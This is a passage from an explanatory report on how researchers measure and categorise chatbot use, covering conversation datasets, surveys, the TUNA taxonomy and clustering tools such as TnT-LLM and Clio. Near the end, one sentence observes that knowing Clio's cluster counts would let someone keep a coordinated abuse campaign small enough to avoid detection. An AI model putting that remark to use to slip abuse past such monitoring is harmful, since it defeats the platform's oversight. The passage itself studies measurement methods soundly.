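The differences between collections matter for testing. Developers increasingly test chatbots with simulated users, language models trained on real conversations to imitate the human side. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each collection and had them all bring the same 100 maths problems to the same chatbot. The chatbot solved 9.6% of the problems with the WildChat user and 26.8% with the ShareChat user. A second, smaller chatbot did as well as the first with the WildChat user but 10 percentage points worse with the ShareGPT user.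 A company comparing the two chatbots could have judged them equal or found the larger one better, depending on which collection it had used to train its simulated user.

### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, published in August 2026, is an attempt to check the companies' accounts from outside. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, who recently finished a doctorate at MIT, led the project. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that they combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. This gave them 24,521 conversations with 85,633 turns (a turn is a prompt and its reply), from 5,000 users of 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

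In one test, the Observatory's researchers took the screening step from Anthropic's economic research, which keeps only conversations that could involve an occupational task, and applied it to their own conversations. It set aside about 48% of them as not work.

The excluded conversations weren't a random half. Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know* (2026), a personal blog post about the report, gives these figures:

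| Content | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Adult and illicit topics | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

Ready Thoughts describes the lower figures as Anthropic's published ones. This is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's economic reports sort conversations by work task, not by how much harassment they contain. The comparison is more likely between the conversations the filter removed and the ones it kept. The percentages must also use different bases or definitions, since sexual content couldn't otherwise be twice as common as all adult and illicit topics together. The direction of the difference is plausible and consistent across all four rows, but the exact sizes are unreliable.

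The filter suits a study of the economy, and Handa and colleagues present their results as a picture of work tasks on a single platform. The filter becomes a problem when others use the results to describe what people do with AI in general. A safety team that took its categories from the economic reports would be starting with data that already lacked much of the intimate and abusive material.

The 48% depends on how many conversations came from each of the seven datasets, so it isn't an estimate for Claude or for chatbots as a whole. If 30% of the conversations in one dataset are unrelated to work and 70% in another, mixing them equally gives 50%. Taking four conversations from the first for every one from the second gives 38%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. One of the seven datasets is WildChat, so the Observatory's data also reflects who visited WildChat. The 48% is more useful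 for showing what a filter can remove than for measuring how much people use AI for work.

### Donated histories and panels

Many chatbots let users download their whole history, and researchers can ask users to donate it. This avoids two of the problems with public collections, because the donors used the ordinary product and had most of these conversations before any researcher contacted them.

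The largest such study outside rich countries is Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's study. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. Participants exported their full ChatGPT histories, ran a script on their own computers to remove names and contact details, and uploaded the rest. This produced 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. Participants also reported their own age and gender, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to guess gender from first names.

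Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more.

The study also shows how a global list can hide local goals. OpenAI's 24 topics sort the four countries' conversations into broad groups such as practical guidance. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella looked for topics separately in each country, they found translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's list puts questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice in the same category, so it is little help to someone writing test cases for either.

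The participants in this study all do paid work online, two thirds are men, and many are students. Few have salaried office jobs, so work is probably undercounted, and the work that does appear leans towards job applications and messages to clients. The study includes no one who uses AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. Participants had a mean of 162 conversations but a median of 60, so a relatively small number of heavy users supplied a large part of the data and strongly influenced the totals.

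A panel works in a similar way, except that people agree to share their conversations over a set period. The Rutgers study is by far the largest panel, with 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by the 65,689 adults among them. A language model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, using only the user's messages. Health was the most common subject, at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images.

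A year of data with known participants allows some comparisons that a one-off sample can't. Health conversations peak at around five or six in the morning, and mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. Rutgers University also reports that 49% of participants had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. An activity can therefore make up a small share of conversations and still involve about half the users.

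But the Rutgers panel's members volunteered, so it leaves out people who would never show a stranger their chat history, and who may well have the most private things to ask. Recruiting more volunteers can't correct this. The panel also covers only ChatGPT. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* uses a smaller American panel that also includes Gemini, with over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people.

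### Surveys

Unlike a single company's logs, a survey can cover people who don't use AI and products from many companies. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, for example, asks respondents which of eleven services, including the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, they used in the past week.

Surveys and chat logs give very different results about how people use AI at work. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which of their job's tasks they use AI for. Voss (2026) reports in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* that the correlation between such answers and the chat logs of OpenAI and Microsoft was as low as 0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Directing an organization's operations is part of the job for 43% of workers, but according to Voss it made up 0.0% of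 use in the logs.

The survey counts workers and the logs count chats, so the two could differ even if both were accurate. Labelling widens the gap. Bick and colleagues say that studies of logs put too many chats into generic activities that occur in many jobs. A restaurant manager who asks AI for a message about next week's shifts would probably say in a survey that AI helps her run the restaurant, but a classifier given only the request would label it as writing.

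Survey respondents forget small requests, may not admit to embarrassing ones, and can only tick the boxes that someone thought to include. Surveys are therefore good for measuring how common a known goal is, but poor for discovering new ones. Open interviews are better for discovery, but for *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic interviewed only people who already had Claude accounts.

### Is companionship the most common use?

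In 2025 the writer Marc Zao-Sanders published a ranking in Harvard Business Review of how people use AI, based on online posts, and therapy and companionship came first. A few months later OpenAI's researchers reported that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. David Deming, an economist on the study, told Marketplace (2025) that companionship on ChatGPT was pretty rare.

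Both results can be right, because they count different things among different people.

From posts, Zao-Sanders could see uses of any product, including Replika and Character.AI, which people choose for company and which OpenAI's logs can't include. He could also see why people valued a conversation, which logs seldom show. But he couldn't see how often each use occurred. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix fifty emails and then talks to it for one night after a death in the family will probably post about the night and not the emails. Searching posts adds further errors, and *REALM* (2025) criticizes earlier social media studies for using simple keyword filters that miss relevant posts and let in irrelevant ones.

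Which category ranks first also depends on how finely the list divides the others. Suppose 12% of posts are about therapy and companionship and 30% are about writing. If the list splits writing into ten equal categories, each will have only 3% of posts, and therapy and companionship will rank well above all of them.

OpenAI's researchers could see the emails, but not messages from teenagers, people who weren't logged in, or people who had opted out of training. They also gave each message a single topic, so a remark about feelings in the middle of a practical request could easily go uncounted. The tenant's nervousness about moving might count as personal reflection if the sample included that message, but not if it included her request for a letter instead. Even 1.9% would come to about 49 million messages a day, based on Harvard Gazette's (2025) figure of 2.6 billion daily ChatGPT messages.

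More recent data help narrow the gap. The Rutgers researchers found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. The share rose to 22% when they had a classifier look for health in every conversation and included emotional support. Emotional support made up a fifth of that 22%, or about 4.4% of all conversations.

| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs | messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
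| Rutgers panel | conversations seeking emotional support | about 4.4% |
| WildChat, as labelled by Suh and Chang | conversations that touch on health or relationships | 37.3% |
| Zao-Sanders | posts about therapy or companionship | first place |

The 37.3% figure comes from a category that also includes ordinary medical questions, and the method allows several labels per conversation. Citing it as proof that over a third of chatbot use is about relationships would therefore be a mistake.

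Companion apps could raise the total, but there is very little public evidence about them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users. Excluding transcripts that were too short, and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, left only 145. Many conversations may therefore be fiction or brief experiments, even on apps built for company. The remaining Replika transcripts averaged 564 turns, and a few very long ones dominated the total number of turns, so a count of messages would mostly describe a small number of heavy users.

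In June, Zao-Sanders (2026) updated the ranking in *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*. Neodata's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* reports that he used nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. Therapy and emotional support came first again. The larger sample makes this result less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't correct for people's tendency to post about some uses and not others.

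On the available evidence, seeking emotional support probably accounts for a low single-digit percentage of general-purpose chatbot use, but is much more important to some users than that figure suggests. A taxonomy should include a category for it whatever its share. Posts and donated transcripts are better for finding out what the category needs to contain, while logs or a panel are better for estimating its size.

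### Questions to ask of a sample

- What did a person have to do for their conversation to be included? Visiting a free website, publishing a link and taking paid online work each attract different people.
- Which products, account types, countries and ages are missing?
- What did the researchers remove before they started counting, and how much of it was there?
- Which months does the sample cover, and do they include school terms?
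- How many people are behind the conversations, and what share comes from the heaviest users?
- Did people know while they were typing that a researcher might read it?
- Can anyone outside the team reread the conversations and label them differently?
- Which missing group would change the result most, and does another source include them?

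## Deriving categories by reading conversations

The traditional way to derive categories from conversations is to read them, note what the user is doing in each, and sort the notes into groups. Readers can notice things they weren't looking for, such as a user who keeps correcting a chatbot's tone. But people can only read hundreds or thousands of conversations, not millions, and two teams that read the same ones may well come up with different categories.

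*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. Thirty of them didn't identify how the researchers had arrived at their categories, and many researchers seemed to have chosen whatever made sense to them. Nickerson and colleagues proposed a method to make the process less arbitrary. Shelby and colleagues followed it to build TUNA, which makes TUNA a good test of how much the method can guarantee.

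### Seven steps

1. Choose the organizing question, which Nickerson and colleagues call the *meta-characteristic*. Every category has to follow from it.
2. Set *ending conditions*, which the taxonomy must meet before work stops.
3. Decide whether to start the next round from data or from ideas.
4. Collect new examples, or think of new categories using theory, earlier research and experience.
5. Look for what the examples have in common, or look for examples that fit the new categories.
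6. Create or revise the taxonomy.
7. Check the ending conditions, and go back to step 3 if the taxonomy doesn't meet them all.

In step 3, a team with many examples but little understanding of the subject should start from data, and a team with few examples but a good understanding should start from ideas. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) recommends at least one round of each. This makes sense for chatbots, because people reading conversations will miss needs that are rare in their sample, while people who only theorize may invent categories for needs that no user has.

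Step 1 doesn't always come first in practice. Nickerson and colleagues admit that they sometimes work out the organizing question only partway through, by asking what theme their draft categories share. They then often drop some categories and add others.

Their worked example sorts mobile phone applications by how people interact with them. They started from data, looking at voice calls, messaging and mobile TV. This gave them two dimensions: whether people use the application in real time or with a delay, and which direction information flows. Five more applications, including navigation and advertising, added a dimension for whether the user makes a payment. In the third round they started from ideas instead, and distinguished applications that anyone can use from those restricted to a group such as a company's staff. By the fifth round they had seven dimensions. In the sixth they looked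 at three more applications and stopped because all three fitted.

By then they had looked at 15 applications. Three applications that happen to fit the categories are weak evidence that the next one will, so a team reading conversations should use a much stricter test.

Nickerson and colleagues also define a taxonomy formally, as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, in which every object has exactly one value in each dimension. A phone application, for example, must be either public or private and can't be both. Shelby and colleagues allow several labels per message because many chat messages combine several requests, so TUNA doesn't meet the definition in the method they followed. It would if every request type were treated as a separate yes-or-no dimension, but it would then have 57 dimensions, and Nickerson and colleagues suggest a limit of about nine.

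### Ending conditions

Some ending conditions can be checked almost mechanically. Nickerson and colleagues suggest confirming that the latest round didn't add, merge or split any categories, that every category has at least one example, and that no category appears twice. Five other conditions require judgement. The right-hand column below gives a possible sign that a taxonomy of chatbot use fails each of these five.

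| Condition | What it requires | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Few enough categories for people to understand and use | Labellers keep searching the list for categories they have already used |
| Robust | Enough categories to separate things that differ in important ways | Requests that a team would handle differently get the same label |
| Comprehensive | A place for every item | The "other" category keeps growing |
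| Extendible | Room for new categories | Adding image requests would mean redefining half the list |
| Explanatory | Categories that help people understand an item without describing every detail | Knowing the label tells nobody anything useful |

Conciseness and robustness can conflict, as Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge. Having several levels helps with this.

It is easy to call a taxonomy extendible, since one can add a category to almost any list, but harder to keep the old labels valid when categories change. If a team splits "advice" into "medical advice" and "other advice", someone has to go back over every conversation already labeled "advice".

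A taxonomy can meet all five conditions and still be useless. The only sufficient condition Nickerson and colleagues can offer is that other people use it, which they admit is circular.

Researchers often cite Nickerson's method without documenting how they followed it. Kundisch and colleagues examined 160 articles whose authors had built a taxonomy, and 77% used the method. That figure overstates the method's popularity, because Kundisch and colleagues found many of the articles by searching for papers that cite it. Only 48% of the articles stated their ending conditions clearly, and only 22% described the whole building process transparently. About a third of the articles in the wider review reported a test of the taxonomy, most often using it to describe or classify real examples. Kundisch and colleagues recommend deciding at the start how to test a taxonomy, and testing it as a separate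 step after building it.

### How TUNA came about

Shelby and colleagues organized TUNA around the question "What is the user asking of the AI system?" and left topic, tone, satisfaction and possible harms for separate analyses. They drew conversations at random from WildChat and ShareGPT, and used machine translation to read those not in English.

Three researchers began with *open coding*, which means giving each item a short label in one's own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. They coded 200 conversations. All three read the same 50 to compare their labels, and they divided the other 150 equally. As they read, they considered which verbs people used, how ambiguous the requests were, whether longer conversations had different topics, and whether anything was unexpected. Their early labels included information seeking, content correction, greetings, persona application and incomplete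 queries.

Those labels vary widely in breadth. Information seeking could cover a large part of all chatbot use, while a greeting may be a single word. This is normal for open coding, which also tends to produce near-duplicates. When one of the researchers later open-coded conversations by topic, the list included both "Writing, advertisement" and "Writing, advertising". These didn't need merging because topics weren't part of TUNA, but keeping both in a finished taxonomy would be a mistake.

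In the second round, the three researchers coded another 200 conversations, and the first author then coded 499 more alone, bringing the total to 899. The team met every week and used *consensus coding*, in which people discuss the items they disagree about until they settle on a label. These discussions help reveal vague definitions, because each person has to explain how they read them. But the agreed labels don't show how often people disagreed at first, or whether the most senior person usually got their way.

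In the third round, the researchers looked through earlier work on information retrieval, speech acts and human-computer interaction for kinds of request that were rare in their sample. They added several, including questions about news and "tip of the tongue" requests, in which someone remembers details of a thing but not its name ("The musical about trains in love"). They also added some of the ways people check that they and the chatbot understand each other. They didn't adopt any existing taxonomy as a whole, since most were designed for other settings, such as libraries.

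This round was useful because even 899 conversations can miss rare kinds of request. If one conversation in a thousand contains a certain kind of request, there is a 41% chance that 899 random conversations won't include it. However, categories from the literature may have few or no examples in the data. The paper's tables count conversations by language and use case but not by request type, so readers can't tell how many examples each category is based on.

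Between August and November 2024, the first two authors grouped the labels into request types, wrote definitions and arranged everything in levels. Some definitions make fine distinctions. A person who can't remember a film's title is making a "refinding request", while someone who wants the word for something they can only describe is doing an "unknown-item search". Text that the user pastes in for the chatbot to summarize is "user-provided content", but a remark that the user is a teacher is "background information". One author then reread the conversations to make sure every user message had a category, and took doubtful cases to the weekly meetings.

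Finally, the first author labelled 294 new conversations, containing 1,247 user messages, between November 2024 and January 2025. Every message fitted the taxonomy, and none required a new category at either of the two upper levels.

### Six modes, 14 strategies and 57 request types

Shelby and colleagues call the top level of TUNA *modes*, the middle level *strategies* and the bottom level *request types*. The table gives the number of request types in each strategy and describes a couple of them.

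| Mode | Strategy | Request types | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Retrieval | 4 | ask for a fact, identify a half-remembered film |
| | Discovery | 4 | find similar games, ask for the best restaurants |
| Information processing and synthesis | Clarification | 2 | ask for an explanation or an example |
| | Distillation | 3 | summarize a report, organize facts in a table |
| | Analysis | 6 | compare two cities, predict an outcome |
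| Procedural guidance and execution | Guidance | 4 | ask for instructions, ask if a plan is feasible |
| | Execution | 4 | do a calculation, fix an error |
| Content creation and transformation | Generation | 3 | write a poem, write code |
| | Modification | 4 | proofread an essay, translate an article |
| Social interaction | Sociability | 3 | chat, say thank you |
| | Shared understanding | 6 | ask what the chatbot meant, correct a misunderstanding |
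| Meta-conversation | System management | 7 | assign a persona, ask for another attempt |
| | Conversation management | 4 | describe one's situation, paste in a text |
| | Communicative status | 3 | type gibberish, abandon a sentence |

TUNA's first four modes cover the work people want done. The other two contain 23 of its 57 request types. TUNA's biggest advantage over the older schemes is that these two modes include corrections, personas and small talk, which do not fit properly into Broder's classes or Bloom's levels.

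Fifty-seven request types are a lot for a labeller to remember, and some distinctions between them depend on the user's state of mind. For example, to tell a refinding request from an unknown-item search, the labeller has to guess whether the user has come across the item before.

### The exam conversation, message by message

Shelby and colleagues label the whole conversation in which the user wants to retake the college entrance exam. The left-hand column below summarizes each of the user's eight messages.

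| What the user does | Labels |
|---|---|
| Mentions having a job and asks if it is possible to quit and retake the exam | background information, feasibility assessment |
| Regrets their degree subject and asks if an older candidate has a future | emotional expression, feasibility assessment |
| Is still hesitating and asks for advice | emotional expression or background information, method recommendation |
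| Wants to study medicine and asks for universities | background information, rate items |
| Finds the suggestions too famous, fears rejection and asks for more ordinary ones | system performance feedback, emotional expression, rate items |
| Asks how to plan and how registration works | method recommendation, how-to instructions |
| Asks for more detail about preparation materials | requesting elaboration |
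| Asks if the exam requires an academic paper | direct fact question |

The eight messages have 15 labels in total, from four of the six modes. The labels show the person moving from asking whether the plan is realistic, in the first two messages, to asking how to carry it out by the sixth.

The example also shows that the definitions are hard to apply, even for the people who wrote them. They define emotional expression as a reaction to what the chatbot has said, such as frustration at a misunderstanding, and they count a mood mentioned as context ("I'm feeling down today") as background information. Yet they label the user's regret about a degree subject as emotional expression, even though it is context. They accept either label for the third message. A team counting how often people express distress could therefore get quite different totals depending on whether its labellers followed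 the definition or the example.

### Has the team read enough?

The usual test of whether a list is complete is *saturation*, the point at which reading more data yields no new categories. Shelby and colleagues claim saturation for modes and strategies because the 294 new conversations required no new ones. They don't claim it for the 57 request types. Nickerson and colleagues suggest the stricter condition that the last round should add nothing at any level.

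The check of 294 random conversations is good evidence that TUNA isn't missing a common strategy, at least for people like the users of WildChat and ShareGPT, but it's weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the first author would have recognized any missing strategy. If a missing strategy appeared in 1% of conversations, there would be only a 5% chance of its not turning up in the check. If it appeared in one in a thousand, the chance would be 75%. A strategy that rare would still appear in about a thousand conversations in the whole of WildChat, which may not matter to a designer but often would to someone studying harm.

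The fact that every message fitted a category is also less impressive than it sounds. TUNA has categories for gibberish, abandoned sentences and background information, and almost anything a person could type would fit one of those or a broad category such as social banter. Knowing how often the labeller hesitated between categories would be more informative. The number of new labels in each batch would also be useful, because readers could then see whether the list was still growing when the team stopped. The paper gives the batch sizes but not that number.

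Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's figures should check them first:

- The researchers report coding 899 conversations but rereading 896. The larger number is probably the right total, since adding the 294 new ones gives the 1,193 they report overall.
- They say that the new conversations had an average of seven user turns, but also give a mean of 4.24. Dividing 1,247 by 294 gives 4.24. The median was only two, so at least half of the conversations were very short.
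- The table of languages for the 294 conversations adds up to 331. Some conversations may count under more than one language, but the table doesn't say so. Its percentages don't match its counts either, with 18 German conversations listed as 0.8%.
- The text says that the Generation strategy has four request types, but describes only three. One possible explanation is that the researchers moved requests to continue an unfinished answer to another strategy and forgot to update the number.

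None of these errors affects the categories. The problem with the language table matters most, because the new conversations are the paper's main evidence that TUNA works outside English, and readers can't tell how many there were in each language.

### Would other people choose the same labels?

Shelby and colleagues relied on weekly discussions and repeated revision instead of calculating an agreement score, which would show how often people working separately choose the same labels. Their reason was that the coding was exploratory and meant to discover concepts.

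This is a good reason for the early rounds. When people are still inventing labels, two of them may call the same thing "fixing text" and "content correction", and a low agreement score would only show that they hadn't settled on wording yet. The reason is weaker for the 294 new conversations, because the categories had names and definitions by then, and the team could have asked a second person to label some of the same messages.

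This matters more because the first author, who had coded 499 conversations alone and helped write the definitions, also labelled all the new conversations. Someone with that experience knows what each category is supposed to contain, even where the written definition is unclear. They may also be inclined to fit an odd message into an existing category, because otherwise they would have to reopen months of work. Labels from a person who had only read the definitions would be a much better test of whether others can use them.

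The researchers acknowledge that some boundaries are subjective, such as the one between asking for examples and for creative writing, and that labellers would need careful training. So a team using TUNA should have two people label the same sample separately before trusting any totals. Fifty conversations of average length contain only about 210 user messages, so this needn't take long. If the two people often disagree about a pair of categories, the team can rewrite the definitions or merge the pair.

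### Categories from before agents were common

The conversations behind TUNA date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to get an answer or a piece of text. People now also use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. TUNA has one request type for asking the system to act in the outside world, "autonomous task completion", and gives ordering a pizza as the example. Booking a flight, paying a bill and deleting old files would also go there, although mistakes in these tasks would have very different consequences.

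People who use agents also do things that TUNA covers only loosely. They approve plans, limit which files the agent may change, and interrupt it when it goes wrong. A labeller could put "yes, go ahead" under "expressing acknowledgment", together with "okay, got it". But permission to delete a folder matters much more than a sign that someone has understood an answer, so a safety team would probably want to count it separately.

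Another gap comes from how the older chatbots behaved. TUNA has a category for users who ask the chatbot to elaborate, but none for users who elaborate because the chatbot asked them to. Shelby and colleagues explain that they left it out because they never saw a chatbot make such a request. Many newer systems ask questions before they start a long task. Users' replies could go under "providing clarification" or "background information", but neither label would show that the system had asked for them. So a taxonomy of what users do can become outdated even if the users haven't changed.

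Shelby and colleagues expect changes of this kind and describe TUNA as "a first, rather than a final iteration". Others can add request types to the existing strategies, or strategies to the existing modes. Being able to extend the taxonomy is a fair answer to the complaint that the logs are old, but someone still has to read newer ones, and collections that include work with agents would be the obvious place to start. The version of the procedure by Kundisch and colleagues has several points at which a team can return to a taxonomy and revise it, so an update wouldn't have to repeat all the earlier work.

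### A narrower taxonomy, from an airport

Kilian and Elsweiler built their taxonomy from interviews with eight information clerks at Munich Airport, who had more than 120 years of experience between them. The interviews took place in December 2016 and January 2017 and lasted about ten hours in total. The researchers picked out 720 requests that travellers had made from the transcripts.

They started with open coding, as Shelby and colleagues did, but soon found that they couldn't label many requests without knowing what the traveller was trying to do. So they went through the interviews again and coded the tasks, such as changing planes or packing a suitcase. They then used *axial coding*, which means looking for connections between labels and arranging them into categories and sub-categories. At this stage they also asked ChatGPT how it would label certain requests, but only after they had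 come up with their own labels. Finally, they used the requests that were hardest to classify to revise the taxonomy. Other teams could easily copy this step, which is useful because difficult cases usually show where a definition is weak.

The resulting taxonomy has 20 main categories and 86 sub-categories. One main category, rules for action, covers what a traveller must or may do. Others cover recommendations, how-to instructions, and the small cues that people need when they get stuck halfway, such as "Do you mean my right or your right?" Kilian and Elsweiler avoided names that only make sense at an airport, using "scheduled event completion time" instead of "flight arrival time", for example.

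The two taxonomies treat the same requests very differently. The TUNA labels in this table are plausible ones based on its definitions.

| Request | Kilian and Elsweiler | TUNA |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the gate for my flight?" | required location | direct fact question |
| "How much free luggage am I allowed?" | allowed quantity | direct fact question |
| "[By w]hat time do I need to arrive?" | deadline | direct fact question |
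| "I missed my flight." | problem-handling approach | background information |
| "What's good here at the airport?" | recommended options | rate items |
| A request to cancel a hotel booking | left out | autonomous task completion |
| A request to write a complaint to the airline | none | functional content generation |

The airport taxonomy separates three questions that TUNA would treat as the same. This helps someone designing an assistant for travellers, because a wrong deadline could make a person miss a flight, while a wrong luggage limit might only cost them a fee. The airport taxonomy also counts "I missed my flight" as a request for help. Under TUNA, which classifies what a message observably does, a labeller might record only that the traveller had described their situation.

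The clerks could also explain what a good answer would be. One of them said that a hungry traveller who asks for a recommendation doesn't want the menu of every restaurant nearby. For "Where is ...?" questions, the clerks could tell how precise to be from where the traveller was. Callers were usually content with a rough location, while people at the counter needed exact directions.

It was also easier to test whether others could use the categories. Kilian and Elsweiler gave 147 of the requests to someone who had taken no part in the research. This person's choices agreed with theirs at 0.84, a high score on a scale that corrects for chance. TUNA lacks such a check, but this one covered only the 20 main categories, not the 86 sub-categories. Kilian and Elsweiler also told the assessor what task each traveller was doing. Someone labelling chatbot logs often wouldn't know this, so agreement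 would probably be lower on ordinary chat messages.

The taxonomy's scope is narrow, with no categories for writing, editing, role-play or talking for company. Kilian and Elsweiler also excluded requests for a service, such as cancelling a booking, because they were studying requests for information. Airport clerks may seldom provide such services, but AI agents increasingly can, so an assistant based on this taxonomy would soon need more categories.

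Clerks are more likely to remember unusual requests than routine questions about gates, so the 720 examples can't show how common each kind of request is. The examples also leave out travellers who found what they needed online and never came to the desk. Kilian and Elsweiler stopped collecting data when they considered it sufficient for their purpose, which is a weaker claim than saturation.

They argue that the categories would also work in other domains, and tried some of them on requests from studies of cooking and of public welfare services. Most of the requests fitted. To classify a question about how long to cook lentils, they would have to add a sub-category for how long an action must take. For a question about the amount of child benefit, they would have to widen a category about prices to include money that people receive. They call this a thought experiment, and a few chosen examples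 are easier to place than every request in a random sample.

The airport taxonomy is a better starting point for building a travel assistant, while comparing everything people do with a general chatbot would require a taxonomy as broad as TUNA. A team could also use both, giving every message a TUNA request type and adding an airport category to messages that ask for information. The three travel questions would then all still be labelled as direct fact questions, and the second label would show whether the traveller needed a place, a quantity or a deadline.

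## Deriving categories with language models

Three people spent months building TUNA from 899 conversations. A language model can process hundreds of thousands, so rare requests are much more likely to turn up. But nobody will have read most of those conversations, so researchers need other ways to judge whether the categories are good.

Researchers mostly derive categories in one of two ways. Either a model writes a list of categories and revises it as it reads more conversations, or a program groups similar conversations and a model then names the groups. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of taxonomies in software engineering, identifies CLIMB, used on labour-market data, and TnT-LLM, used on chatbot conversations, as state-of-the-art methods that need no existing list of categories.

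### Revising a list batch by batch

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, describe a procedure they developed at Microsoft to find out what people wanted from Bing Copilot:

1. Have a model summarize each conversation in about 20 words, and tell it what the taxonomy is for.
2. Give the model a first batch of summaries and have it propose categories, each with a name and a short description. The prompt sets the number of categories and the length of their names.
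3. Give the model the next batch together with the current list. It judges how well the list fits the new summaries, points out problems and rewrites the list.
4. Repeat step 3 a set number of times.
5. Have the model review the final list for format and quality.

Suppose the first batch contains mostly requests to write emails and look up facts, and the model proposes the categories "writing" and "information". A second batch full of half-finished drafts might lead it to split "writing" into "drafting" and "editing". If a later batch includes people who just want to chat, the model has to add a category, merging two old ones if the list is already at its limit. Wan and colleagues used batches of 200 summaries and asked for 10 intents and 25 topics. They chose those numbers themselves, so the totals are not evidence of how many intents or topics people have.

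Later steps can't recover anything the summaries leave out. A 20-word summary of the tenant's conversation about the lease would probably omit her nervousness about moving. *TaxCE* (2026) partly avoids this by having a cheap model split each document into segments and label the intent of each one. A stronger, more expensive model then builds the taxonomy from far less text.

Wan and colleagues compare their procedure to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which makes a small adjustment after each batch of data to reduce the error. The comparison helps explain the design, but their procedure is less tightly controlled than gradient descent, where the error is a number and the engineer sets the size of each adjustment. In their procedure, the language model determines both what is wrong with the list of categories and how much to change, so one late batch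 full of homework questions could undo categories that suited all the earlier batches.

Researchers can add a level by running the procedure again inside each category. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) did this with 182,330 WildChat conversations and got 28 topics and 455 subtopics.

### Embeddings and k-means

To group conversations by similarity, a program needs to measure how similar two texts are. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. This invented example uses only two and gives each a meaning to keep the arithmetic simple.

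| Summary | Topic (0 = housing, 6 = jobs) | Action (0 = explain, 4 = write) |
|---|---|---|
| A: explain a clause in a rental contract | 0 | 0 |
| B: write a letter to a landlord | 0 | 4 |
| C: explain a clause in a job contract | 6 | 0 |
| D: write a job application | 6 | 4 |

*K-means* is a simple way to sort such texts into a chosen number of groups, called k:

1. Pick k starting points as the centres of the groups.
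2. Put each text in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text changes group.

Suppose k = 2 and the starting centres are A and C. B is 4 away from A and about 7.2 away from C, so it joins A. D is closer to C, so it joins C. The centres then move to (0, 2) and (6, 2). No text changes group, so the procedure stops with one group about housing and one about jobs.

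If the starting centres are A and B instead, C joins A, because it is 6 away from A and about 7.2 away from B, and D joins B. The centres move to (3, 0) and (3, 4), and again no text changes group. The groups are now explaining and writing, so the same method has produced two different taxonomies from the same four texts.

The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the tightest grouping, often the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from each text to its centre. Grouping by topic (housing and jobs) gives 4 × 2² = 16, while grouping by task (explaining and writing) gives 4 × 3² = 36, so the topic grouping is kept. The task grouping would have been more useful to a designer who wanted to know what people ask the system to do.

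Leaving the subject out of the summaries as far as possible can fix this. C and D might then get a topic number of 2 instead of 6. Grouping by action (explaining and writing) would score 4 × 1² = 4, against 16 for grouping by topic (housing and jobs), so the grouping by action would be chosen.

### Grouping first and naming afterwards

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, controls the summaries in this way. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

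1. Ask a model a question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request is, and keep a short answer without names or other identifying details.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means, using up to many thousands of groups.
4. Show a model 50 random answers from a group and the 50 closest answers outside it. Have it write a name and description that fit the group and set it apart from its neighbours.
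5. Arrange the groups in levels.

Without the outside examples in step 4, a model naming a group of requests about Python errors might call it "programming help", and then give the neighboring group the same name.

In step 5, Clio embeds each group's name and description and gathers related groups into collections of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each collection, removes duplicates across all the collections, and assigns every group to the best category. It then renames each category to match the groups it contains.

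The number of categories shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level. With L levels, the factor is (number at the top ÷ number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1)). For three levels, with 1,000 categories at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100. As with TnT-LLM, the researchers largely choose the shape of the taxonomy.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. A team that already has the summaries can try a different number of clusters or a different naming prompt for a few dollars.

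Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's runs exactly because the company doesn't publish its values of k. Someone who knew those values could work out how small to keep a coordinated abuse campaign so that it didn't form its own group.

### What the 2024 tests measured

Both teams used models that are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the procedures work today. The test designs are of more lasting interest.

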